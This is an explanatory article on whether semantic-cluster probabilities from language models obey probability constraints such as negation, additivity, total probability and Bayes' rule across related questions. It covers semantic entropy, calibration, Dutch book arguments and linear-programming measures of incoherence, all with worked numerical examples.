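# Do semantic-cluster probabilities in language models stay coherent across logically related questions?

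## What is a semantic-cluster probability, and what is coherence?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. If it is asked the same question a hundred times, its answers will usually differ in wording and sometimes in substance, because it picks each word at random, weighted by probability. Answers that share a meaning form a semantic cluster. The cluster's share of the model's answer probability is its semantic-cluster probability, or cluster probability for short. This probability might measure how sure the model is of an answer. If 95 answers out of 100 name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, for example, the model may be about 95 per cent sure that he directed it.

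Numbers that measure confidence must be consistent with one another, however. The answers to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", "Did someone else direct it?" and "Which films did Fincher direct?" are logically related, so probability theory constrains their probabilities jointly. Researchers have mostly tested such constraints not on cluster probabilities but on other kinds of probability obtained from a model, so each kind needs a precise definition.

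### From tokens to meanings

A language model generates text one token at a time, as Keeling and Street (2024) describe in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For any input, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every token in its vocabulary, which estimates how likely that token is to come next. These numbers sum to 1. To write text, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. For example, it may draw "David" after "Who directed Fight Club?" and then "Fincher" after the question followed by "David".

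The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of only about 0.000014. A low string probability is therefore weak evidence that the model would give a different answer on another try, since the same answer may have many possible wordings.

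Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Counted as strings, the top answer has an even chance. Counted as meanings, Paris has 0.9. In symbols, for a question x and a cluster c of strings s,

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all strings s in c.

Wording can also move probability around inside a cluster without changing its total. In an example from Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. One prompt splits the probability 0.45 and 0.15 between them. A reworded prompt with the same information splits it 0.20 and 0.40. The likeliest phrase has changed and the probability of the urgent meaning is still 0.60. (The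 example is invented; a real rewording may well move the total too.)

The x in the formula is the question, so each question has its own distribution over answers. The cluster probabilities for a single question always sum to 1, regardless of what the model has learned, but the formula doesn't guarantee that probabilities for different questions are consistent with each other. "Who directed Fight Club?" and "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" are different inputs, so any agreement between their probabilities comes from training.

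### The semantic-entropy procedure

Nobody can list every string that means "Paris", so we have to estimate the sum. The usual method comes from Kuhn and colleagues. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw would have produced a different answer. For short answers, the procedure is as follows.

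The first step is to sample answers. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten per question at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token distribution before each draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged. They also restricted each draw to the fifty most likely tokens and to the top tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. Cluster probabilities always depend on these sampling settings, which matter more for coherence than they did for the original purpose. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 was best for telling right answers from wrong ones, but at 0.5 a choice between two tokens at 60 and 40 per cent becomes one at 69 and 31.

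The next step is to group answers that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. The question is included because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that Paris is the capital of France. A second model judges entailment. In the 2023 version, this was a small classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The 2024 version used GPT-3.5, prompted to give the same labels.

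The program then groups the answers. The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster and adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other. If no cluster matches, the answer starts a new one.

The final step is to add up the probability in each cluster. The original method also computes the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x). The method is named after this quantity, semantic entropy, which is low when one cluster holds nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models of the Llama 2 generation, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for entropy over strings. These comparisons tested error detection on separate questions, so they leave open whether the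 underlying cluster probabilities agree from one question to the next.

Grouping the answers takes the most judgement. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 pairs of answers by hand for each of two question sets, and their classifier agreed with the labels about 93 per cent of the time on one set and 95 per cent on the other. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, agreement fell to 61 per cent. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the clusters can depend on the order in which answers are compared, though they saw little trouble from this in practice.

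An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows a different kind of failure. Asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, the model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the procedure put the answers in two clusters and scored the model as uncertain. Yet both answers are true if the full date is correct.

### Two estimates from ten answers

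There are two ways to compute a cluster's probability. The first adds up the string probabilities of the sampled answers in the cluster and divides by the total over all clusters. The second takes the fraction of sampled answers that fall in the cluster, so a cluster with six answers out of ten gets 0.6. An invented sample of answers to "Who directed Fight Club?" shows the difference.

| Sampled answer | Times drawn | String probability | Cluster |
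|---|---|---|---|
| David Fincher. | 3 | 0.30 | Fincher |
| It was David Fincher. | 2 | 0.12 | Fincher |
| Fincher directed it. | 1 | 0.06 | Fincher |
| Quentin Tarantino. | 2 | 0.10 | Tarantino |
| It was Quentin Tarantino. | 1 | 0.02 | Tarantino |
| Sofia Coppola. | 1 | 0.05 | Coppola |

Counting gives Fincher 0.60, Tarantino 0.30 and Coppola 0.10. Using likelihood, the Fincher strings sum to 0.48 out of 0.65, so Fincher gets 0.74, Tarantino 0.18 and Coppola 0.08. The remaining 0.35 of the model's probability belongs to strings that did not come up in the sample. The likelihood sum should include each distinct string only once. Adding a string's likelihood each time it came up would weight it by both likelihood and frequency, and Fincher would rise to 0.82.

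With enough samples the two estimates converge, and Farquhar and colleagues found that they detected errors about equally well. Researchers often choose between them based on their access to the model. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, only the likelihood version needs the model's sequence probabilities, so counting also works on commercial models that return only text. Both are still in use, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) treats them as separate measures and calls the entropy computed from counts "cluster-assignment entropy".

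One reason to prefer counting when testing coherence is that it estimates, roughly, the share of the model's answer probability that falls in each cluster. When Farquhar and colleagues compute string probabilities, they normalise for length by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of summing them. The fifty-word string from earlier then scores 0.8, the same as a one-word answer with a probability of 0.8. This keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long, but they concede that it has little theoretical justification. The scores can also add up to more than 1, and rescaling them does not recover each cluster's share of the probability.

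Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a cluster's probability. If the true probability is 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, so two estimates from separate samples will often differ by 0.2. Small clusters may not appear at all. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) use a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare. They calculate that ten draws should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four. They also compared count-based entropy at various sample sizes with a reference computed from 100 answers and their likelihoods, and found that it was too low at the usual sizes. Missed meanings affect coherence more directly, because any meaning missing from the sample gets an estimated probability of exactly zero.

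More samples would help, but they require more computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for semantic entropy at five to ten times that for a single answer. A set of six linked questions would therefore take 30 to 60 times as much, which may be part of why studies of coherence tend to use methods that need less computation.

### Token probability and stated confidence

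A readout is any method of getting a probability from a model. Alongside repeated sampling, Keeling and Street describe two other readouts that take less computation, using the same film as their example.

Token probability is the probability that the model's output layer assigns to an answer token. For example, given the prompt "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", the model might assign 0.75 to the token "True". One run is enough because there is no sampling noise. A popular variant, P(True), first samples several answers, lists them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and then asks the model whether a particular one is true. Kuhn and colleagues note that P(True) works poorly unless the prompt also contains solved examples.

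Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how confident it is. For example, when asked "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", it might write "75%". This works with any chatbot. But the number is sampled text and may change on a second try, so measuring stated confidence carefully also requires repeated sampling.

The three readouts use three different prompts. The open question requires the model to produce Fincher's name unaided, while the other two prompts supply the name and ask the model to judge it. There is no mathematical reason for the readings to match, so Dixon treats the probability of a phrase and a printed percentage as separate measurements. If a study finds that token probabilities are incoherent, it takes a further argument or experiment to conclude the same about cluster probabilities.

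### Credence and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. Anyone who uses one of the three readouts to measure what a model "thinks" is treating that readout as a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who do this mostly mean that the model literally has degrees of belief. Whether models do have them is a separate question.

A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes agrees with all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual axioms: every probability lies between 0 and 1, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. The constraints on logically related questions all follow from these axioms.

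Why should credences obey the axioms? The classic argument, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, goes through betting. Take a ticket that pays $1 if some proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in the proposition should regard 60 cents as a fair price, at which they would either buy the ticket or sell it. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each fair at the person's own prices, that together lose the person money whatever happens. De Finetti called credences coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. His theorem is that this is the same thing as obeying the axioms: prices that no probability distribution could produce always allow a Dutch book, and prices that come from a probability distribution never do. (The second half, the converse, got its general proofs from Lehman and Kemeny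 in 1955.)

If someone's credences in a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, a bookie can offer them two bets that together lose money whichever is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a credence of 0.51 in each. The bookie sells them a ticket on each, for $1.02 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so they lose two cents. If their credences were 0.45 each, the bookie would instead buy both tickets from them for 90 cents and collect $1, leaving them ten cents worse off.

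This argument is weaker than it looks as an account of rational conduct, because a person can refuse to bet, and the same two bets placed the other way round are a sure gain. Coherence can also be too strict a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who has no idea whether a complicated statement is a logical truth. If it is, the axioms require a credence of 1, yet 0.5 seems more sensible. The theorem is still useful for language models, which place no bets, because it gives an exact test of whether a set of numbers could all be probabilities from one distribution. The size of the sure loss is one natural measure of how badly the set fails.

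The BSkyB example fails the test within a single question. One third of the answers were "1998" and two thirds were "1 October 1998". If these shares are read as credences in the two propositions, the exact date is twice as probable as the year that contains it. A bookie could buy the ticket on the year for 33 cents, sell the ticket on the date for 67, and end up at least 34 cents ahead whenever the launch took place. The model's answers are not at fault, since they are all compatible and may differ only in precision. The mistake is to treat the probability of *giving* an answer as the probability that the answer is *true*. A coherence test of cluster probabilities has to use questions whose possible answers exclude one another, or merge the clusters that overlap. Otherwise some of the measured incoherence will come from the grouping.

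### Calibration is something else

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give to statements match how often those statements turn out true. For example, 70 per cent of the statements they put at 70 per cent are true.

Cluster probability is well calibrated in at least some models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. It sampled answers at temperature 1, used a strong language model to reduce each to a short canonical answer, and took the share of the largest cluster as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only been through next-token training, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before it answered. The study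 treated each question separately, so it did not test whether cluster probabilities are coherent across related questions.

Probabilities can be calibrated on each question separately and still be incoherent across related questions. Suppose a forecaster covers ten cities, and it rains in seven. Asked whether it will rain, she says 70 per cent for every city, which is perfectly calibrated. Asked later whether it will stay dry, she says 40 per cent for five of the cities, two of which stay dry, and 20 per cent for the other five, one of which stays dry. These answers are perfectly calibrated too. But her two probabilities for each city should sum to 1, and they sum to 1.1 for the first five cities and 0.9 for the rest. A bookie trading one-dollar bets with her at those probabilities could make a certain profit of ten cents on each city. The ten sums average exactly 1, so a study that reported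 only the average would miss the incoherence.

Probabilities can also be coherent but inaccurate. A second forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain and a 90 per cent chance of dry weather in all ten cities. Her numbers sum to 1 in each city, so no bookmaker can make a sure profit from her, but she is badly wrong. Language models can err in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method misses errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. If a model wrongly named Tarantino as the film's director in all ten samples, denied every time that anyone else had directed it, and always included it in a list of his work, its cluster probabilities would be fully coherent.

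## Which constraints link the answers to related questions?

A test of coherence needs at least two questions, because the cluster probabilities for a single question always satisfy the probability axioms. Nakkiran and colleagues treat the grouping of answers as a function that assigns every string the model could write to exactly one class, so the class probabilities sum to 1, as the string probabilities do. If a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with Canberra 70 per cent of the time, Sydney 25 per cent and Melbourne 5 per cent, the probability of "Sydney or Melbourne" is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 for the same reason. The axioms require nothing more, and a model that named Australian cities at random would also satisfy them. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, therefore treat summing to 1 as a baseline for sampling methods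 and not as a point in their favour.

### Why separate prompts should agree

Sampling does not force the answers to "Is it Canberra?" to be consistent with the answers to the open question, so we need some other reason to expect them to agree.

Matta and colleagues explain these constraints using possible worlds. A model that is unsure of Australia's capital is unsure which world it is in. In the worlds where the capital is Canberra, "Canberra" is the right reply to the open question and "yes" is the right reply to "Is it Canberra?". Both replies are right in exactly the same worlds, so a coherent credence gives them the same probability. The two prompts give two estimates of this single probability. Someone who tells one friend that it will probably rain, and another that it is even more likely to rain and be cold, has contradicted themselves even though the conversations were separate.

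Matta and colleagues fill a gap in this argument by explicitly assuming sampling faithfulness, which means that the share of sampled answers in a cluster equals the model's credence in that answer. This assumption could be false, because the spread of answers comes from random draws of tokens, which needn't reflect uncertainty about the world. If cluster probabilities violate a constraint, then either the model's credences are incoherent or the cluster probabilities are not its credences. Either way, a program that combines cluster probabilities as if they came from one distribution will make errors.

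The prompts should also be independent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes probabilities gathered in separate interactions from those gathered in a single chat, and treats coherence within one chat as the weaker property. If a model has just written "85%", that number is in its context when it is asked the negated question, so it can get 15% by subtraction. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put each question in a fresh session because related questions often come from different users in practice. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that the prompts should all give the model the same role. If one prompt asks for an optimist's view and another for a sceptic's, the two answers need not agree.

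### One proposition, three questions

Suppose the same model also answers two yes/no questions about the capital of Australia. The numbers are invented, and each prompt would have to specify that "it" means the capital.

| Question | Answer | Cluster probability | Implied probability of Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Is it Canberra? | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
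| Is it true that it is not Canberra? | Yes | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A single distribution gives Canberra a single probability, so the last column ought to contain the same number three times.

The constraint on **negation** is

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

Here the two yes/no questions give 0.85 + 0.35 = 1.20. The test needs both prompts because the "yes" and "no" shares for "Is it Canberra?" alone, 0.85 and 0.15, add up to 1 for the same reason that the cities' shares did.

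The wording of the negation matters. "Isn't it Canberra?" invites a "yes" from people who think that it is. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) avoids this by asking "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which differ by one word. It also repeats the analysis without labels such as "contradiction", since a model might misread the double negative "not a contradiction". Some apparent negations aren't negations. The answers to "Will she win the election?" and "Will she lose the election?" can both be "no" if she withdraws. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) generated negated forecasting questions automatically and used a language model to reject pairs that were not true opposites.

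The **open and yes/no forms** of a question should also agree:

P("Canberra" to the open question) = P("yes" to "Is it Canberra?").

The example violates the constraint by 0.15. But the probabilities from the open question and the negated question add up to 0.70 + 0.35 = 1.05, which is close to 1, so a study that compared only those two questions would find little wrong with this model.

### Exclusive answers, conjunctions and entailment

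**Additivity** means that if exactly one of several answers is true, their probabilities must sum to 1, even when each answer is tested with a separate yes/no question. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.85 for Canberra, so its "yes" probabilities for Sydney, Melbourne and everywhere else must total 0.15. If the list of cities is incomplete, the sum can be less than 1 but not more.

Additivity also applies to part of a list. Andrews and Sarkar asked models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in a given range. In one particularly bad case, a model stated 0.4000 for a loss of up to one standard deviation and 0.3833 for a gain of less than one. It stated 0.8167 for the two ranges combined, but the parts add up to 0.7833. These were stated confidences, but the same equation would apply to the share of "yes" answers to each question.

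The prompt should state the possible answers. Li and colleagues repeat a paragraph in every prompt that defines three labels and says that exactly one applies. Without such a paragraph, a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question may not cover the same possibilities. For example, a model asked "Which is Australia's capital, Sydney or Melbourne?" has to divide its probability between two wrong cities, and that split doesn't constrain how it should answer "Is Sydney the capital?".

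For a **conjunction**, the parts only set limits. If P(A) = a and P(B) = b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.85 to Canberra being the capital of Australia and 0.90 to Wellington being the capital of New Zealand. The conjunction can't be more probable than either part, so its probability is at most 0.85. Canberra is wrong with probability 0.15 and Wellington with probability 0.10, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 0.25, which leaves at least 0.75 for the conjunction. The conjunction has to equal the product of the two probabilities, 0.765, only if the propositions are independent.

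"Canberra or Wellington" (or both) has limits of its own, between 0.90 and 1. But once the conjunction has a probability, the disjunction has no freedom left, because

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

If the model gives the conjunction 0.80, the disjunction must get 0.95. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) distinguish equations like this one, where some probabilities determine another, from inequalities, which arise because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Random noise will almost always break an equation slightly, but a noisy model can still satisfy an inequality by a wide margin.

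If A **entails** B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). If the capital is Canberra, it is not Sydney, so when Canberra has a probability of 0.85, "Is it true that it is not Sydney?" must get a "yes" probability of at least 0.85. The upper limit on a conjunction is a special case, since a conjunction entails each of its parts.

A set of answers can pass every check on two propositions and still be incoherent. For example, a model might give 0.5 to each of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne being the capital of Australia, and 0 to any two of them both being the capital. Each conjunction is within its limits for every pair of cities, but the three probabilities add up to 1.5. Detecting this requires checking the whole set at once. Andrews and Sarkar do so by dividing the possibilities into atoms, the finest outcomes that the questions can distinguish. Here, the atoms might be Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and anywhere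 else. Every proposition is then a set of atoms, and the answers are coherent if some assignment of probabilities to the atoms reproduces them all.

### Questions built from subquestions

Many questions contain another question. To name the capital of the country that hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics, one has to know which country that was. If z stands for the possible answers to the subquestion, the law of **total probability** says

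P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), summed over all z,

where P(X | z) is the probability of X given z. Suppose the model names Australia as the host with probability 0.90 and Greece with probability 0.10. Given Australia, it says Canberra with probability 0.70. Given Greece, it never does. The full question should therefore get "Canberra" with probability 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.63. If the model says "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time instead, its confidence depends on whether someone asks the question whole or in parts.

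Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applies this law where the model has to infer z from evidence. For example, a prompt might describe a news source's past reports without saying whether the source is careful or careless. Five separate prompts then ask for the probability that the source's latest claim is true, the probability of each of the two kinds of source, and the probability of the claim given each kind. Potash measures the model's stated confidence and only uses cases where the kind of source makes a real difference to the claim's probability, because otherwise the weighted average would equal the direct answer no matter how badly the model judged the source.

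Matta and colleagues apply a shorter version of the law to actual cluster probabilities. They take two-step questions from an existing collection, sample 16 answers to each question, and group the answers by meaning. They require the confidence in the full question to equal the confidence in the correct first step times the confidence in the second step given the first. This equation works for the Olympic example because Canberra is the capital of only one candidate host, but it fails when different first steps lead to the same final answer.

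For cluster probabilities, the product of the two steps' probabilities is in general only a lower limit on the probability of the correct final answer, because a wrong first step can still lead to that answer. Asked "Which currency does the country that hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics use today?", a model might give 0.60 to Spain, which is correct, 0.30 to Italy and 0.10 to the United States. If it gives the right currency for each country, it should answer "the euro" with probability 0.90, since Spain and Italy both use it. The product for Spain is only 0.60, so the test would record a violation of 0.30 even though the model is coherent. The product rule is exact under Matta and colleagues' definition, which counts an answer to the full question as correct only if both steps are right. But the euro cluster includes every sampled answer of "the euro", whichever country led to it.

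The same problem affects their test of entailment, which requires a model to be at least as confident in the second step, once told the correct first step, as in the full question. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that Spain or Italy hosted the 1988 Summer Olympics, so it is certain that the host's currency is the euro. When told that the host was South Korea, it divides its probability between the won and the yen. Its confidence drops because the new information was unexpected, which the probability axioms allow. The requirement holds if the model's answer to the full question depends on the correct first step, and a careful test would check for this dependence.

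### Turning a question round

A relation between two things can be stated from either end. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) describes a relation as a set of ordered pairs, and its inverse as the relation that runs the other way. "Gold has atomic number 79" and "79 is the atomic number of gold" state one fact and must have one probability. (The title refers to a failure described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), in which models trained on a fact in one direction could not produce it in the other.)

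Open questions need more care. Elements and atomic numbers correspond one-to-one, so a model should answer "gold" to "Which element has atomic number 79?" exactly as often as it answers "79" to "What is the atomic number of gold?" A model with probabilities of 0.90 for one and 0.60 for the other is incoherent. Its wrong answers don't have to match, because they can be different errors. Answering "platinum" to the first question gives platinum the wrong atomic number, while answering "78" to the second gives gold the wrong one.

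A model that knows Elizabeth II's whole family will answer "Who is the mother of Charles III?" with Elizabeth every time. It may answer "Who is a child of Elizabeth II?" with Charles, Anne, Andrew or Edward, perhaps a quarter of the time each. Elizabeth then has a probability of 1.00 and Charles 0.25, which is consistent because all four names are correct. For a fair comparison, we could ask "Is Charles III a child of Elizabeth II?", where the probability of "yes" must match the probability of Elizabeth in the first question. We could also ask for a list of all her children and count how often Charles is on it.

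Studies of reversal don't always need this distinction, since many of them score accuracy on a single expected answer. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) uses both husband–wife and parent–child relations. If the questions were asked in an open form, only the husband–wife ones would have to match, and only if nobody has remarried or the question gives a date. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) separates the direction of a question from its wording. "Whose child is A?" uses the word "child" but asks for the parent, so it should get the same answers as "Who is A's parent?", however many children the parent has.

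*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names in "A is B" may not give a valid inverse, so a test built that way may reward a model for reversing statements it shouldn't. For example, "every capital is a city" is true but becomes false when reversed.

Conditional statements are the usual trap. *The Reversal Curse* suggests "X implies Y" and "not X implies not Y" as a pair for future tests. The second does not follow from the first, though "not Y implies not X" does. Probabilities make matters looser still. **Bayes' rule** is the only link between P(B given A) and P(A given B):

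P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B).

Suppose 5 per cent of a clinic's patients have flu, 15 per cent have a fever, and 90 per cent of those with flu have a fever. The probability of flu given a fever is then 0.90 × 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.30. With these rates of flu and fever, it would be incoherent to give the two conditional probabilities the same value. The probability of no flu given no fever also differs from 0.90, at about 0.99. A test of two events, A and B, therefore has to ask for four probabilities, those of each event on its own and of each given the other. Paleka and colleagues build the link from a simpler equation, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). Since P(B) × P(A given B) also equals P(A and B), Bayes' rule follows.

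### When a constraint does not apply

Matta and colleagues assume that each question has exactly one correct class of answers. The constraints that link open questions to yes/no questions depend on this assumption, which is false in several ordinary cases.

**Several correct answers.** South Africa has three capitals. A well-informed model might answer "What is the capital of South Africa?" with Pretoria half the time and divide the rest between Cape Town and Bloemfontein. When asked separately whether each city is a capital, it should answer "yes" with a probability near 1, so these three probabilities should sum to nearly 3. As in the example of Elizabeth's children, the probabilities for the open question measure how likely the model is to give each correct answer.

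**False presuppositions.** "What is the capital of Nauru?" presupposes that Nauru has a capital. Officially it doesn't, although its government is in the district of Yaren. "The capital is not Yaren" could mean that Nauru has some other capital, which is false, or only that Yaren is not its official capital, which is true. On the first reading, "The capital is Yaren" and "The capital is not Yaren" are both false, so their probabilities can properly sum to less than 1. Asking "Is it true that Yaren is not an official capital?" removes the ambiguity. Paleka and colleagues face a related problem with conditional forecasts, such as whether a match will be cancelled if it rains. When the condition isn't met, they resolve the question to "None" instead of true or false.

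Answers to the same question can differ in precision. In the BSkyB example, some of the probability went to "1 October 1998" instead of "1998". Comparing the share of "1998" with the "yes" share for "Was it launched in 1998?" would then show a violation, even though the model had only been more specific. Asking for a year, or counting every full date in 1998 towards the year, avoids this.

Excluding refusals can distort a comparison between related questions. Suppose that out of 100 samples, 56 answer "Canberra", 24 name another city and 20 are refusals such as "I don't know". Canberra then has 0.56 of all replies and 0.70 of those that name a city. Matta and colleagues exclude refusals, which would give 0.70. That seems sensible for a single question, but if the model never refuses the yes/no question, its 0.85 there covers every sample, while the 0.70 covers only the samples that name a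 city. If a study reports the refusal rate for each form of the question, readers can judge how much of the gap refusals could explain.

The sampling temperature can also create violations. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a coherent model replies with a single token and gives "yes" a probability of 1/3 for each of three mutually exclusive answers, each "yes" falls to 0.20 and the three sum to 0.60 instead of 1. The negation check would not detect this, because "not A" rises from 2/3 to 0.80 and the pair still sums to 1. In an open question with three equally likely one-token answers, each answer would stay at 1/3. Matta and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so some of the incoherence they measured may come from that setting. Sampling at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, avoids the problem.

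### Yes/no questions and token probability

Token probability is closely connected to cluster probability in one case, when the model answers a yes/no question immediately. The first token usually settles the answer. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes, it is" all belong to the "yes" cluster and begin with a form of the same word, so sampling many answers at temperature 1 mostly means sampling that first token repeatedly.

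Li and colleagues read token probability this way from Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, with its reasoning switched off. They add up the probabilities of all forms of "yes" and "no" among the 100 likeliest first tokens, then rescale the two totals to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the totals typically summed to 0.968. The remaining 0.032 belonged to other openings, perhaps "It is" or "Correct". A method based on sampling would also assign answers with those openings to clusters.

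Suppose "yes" and "no" together hold 0.968 of the probability, and the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.85. The model then begins with "yes" 0.85 × 0.968 = 0.823 of the time. The probability of the "yes" cluster would be 0.823 if no other opening meant "yes" and 0.855 if every other opening did. It therefore differs from the rescaled probability by less than three percentage points, provided that answers beginning with "yes" do mean yes. The gap can be much larger for complicated questions. When Li and colleagues asked whether one of two labels applied, "yes" and "no" together held less than 0.8 of the probability in 30 per cent of cases. At exactly 0.8, a rescaled probability of 0.85 could correspond to a cluster probability anywhere from 0.68 to 0.88.

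So if token probabilities violate the negation constraint, that is good evidence that cluster probabilities violate it in a similar way, provided the prompts are the same and the model answers immediately. It is no evidence about the open question, where the model has to produce "Canberra" unaided.

The connection breaks when the model reasons before it answers, as many current models do. The model first writes a chain of reasoning r and then an answer y, so the probability of the answer is

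P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(y | x, r), summed over all chains r.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) separates this sum from the probability the same model gives an answer without reasoning, and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses a separate symbol to distinguish the two. There are also many intermediate probabilities, which *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks by computing a new distribution over final answers after each step of reasoning.

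Suppose the model would say "yes" to "Is it Canberra?" with probability 0.85 if it answered at once. When it reasons first, 95 chains out of 100 end with Canberra as the capital, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.99. The other five end with Sydney, and "yes" then has a probability of 0.01. The cluster probability is the average over all the chains, about 0.94. Estimating it requires repeated sampling or averaging the final token probability over many chains, because the token probability is 0.85 before the reasoning and either 0.99 or 0.01 at the end of a single chain.

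The sum over chains of reasoning has the same form as the law of total probability for subquestions, but it always holds, because all its terms come from one prompt and it describes how the program generates an answer. The law for subquestions compares probabilities from different prompts, so a model can violate it even if every chain of reasoning works through the same subquestions.

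## How is incoherence measured?

In the Canberra example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 for the statement and 0.35 for its negation, so the two sum to 1.20 instead of 1. Researchers measure this incoherence in three ways, which can rank the same violations differently.

All three treat the cluster probabilities as exact, but each probability is estimated from a limited number of answers. Sampling error will make even a perfectly coherent model appear to violate the constraints, so we need to know how large a violation such a model would show before we can interpret the one we measured.

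### Gaps and guaranteed profits

The simplest measure is the absolute gap between the two sides of a constraint. For the Canberra pair it is |0.85 + 0.35 − 1| = 0.20. This is easy to read, but every constraint has its own gap, and a gap of 0.20 may not be equally bad in a sum of two probabilities and a sum of ten.

Andrews and Sarkar put all constraints on one scale by betting against the model. Their measure is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked, where the stake is the amount that a ticket pays out. If p is the model's probability for event i, a ticket with stake b costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. A negative stake means selling the ticket. In symbols, the profit is

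max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1.

Here Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The payoffs are linear in the stakes, so linear programming (a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints) finds the best set of bets exactly.

For the Canberra pair, the bettor sells half a ticket on each statement and collects 0.425 + 0.175 = 0.60. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.10 whatever the capital is.

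That 0.10 is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. Lowering 0.85 to 0.75 and 0.35 to 0.25 makes the pair sum to 1, and no coherent pair is closer. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit and this distance are always equal.

At coherent prices, a bettor's expected profit is zero if outcomes follow the same probabilities. Moving every price by at most 0.10 can add at most 10 cents of expected profit per dollar staked. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it is also at most 10 cents per dollar. The proof then uses the minimax theorem from game theory to show that some set of bets always reaches this limit.

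Their stock-return example works the same way with three events. A model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges, which sum to 0.7833, but assigned 0.8167 to the combined range. The gap is 0.0334. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes 0.0334 / 3 = 0.0111 whatever the stock does. The nearest coherent probabilities are about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056.

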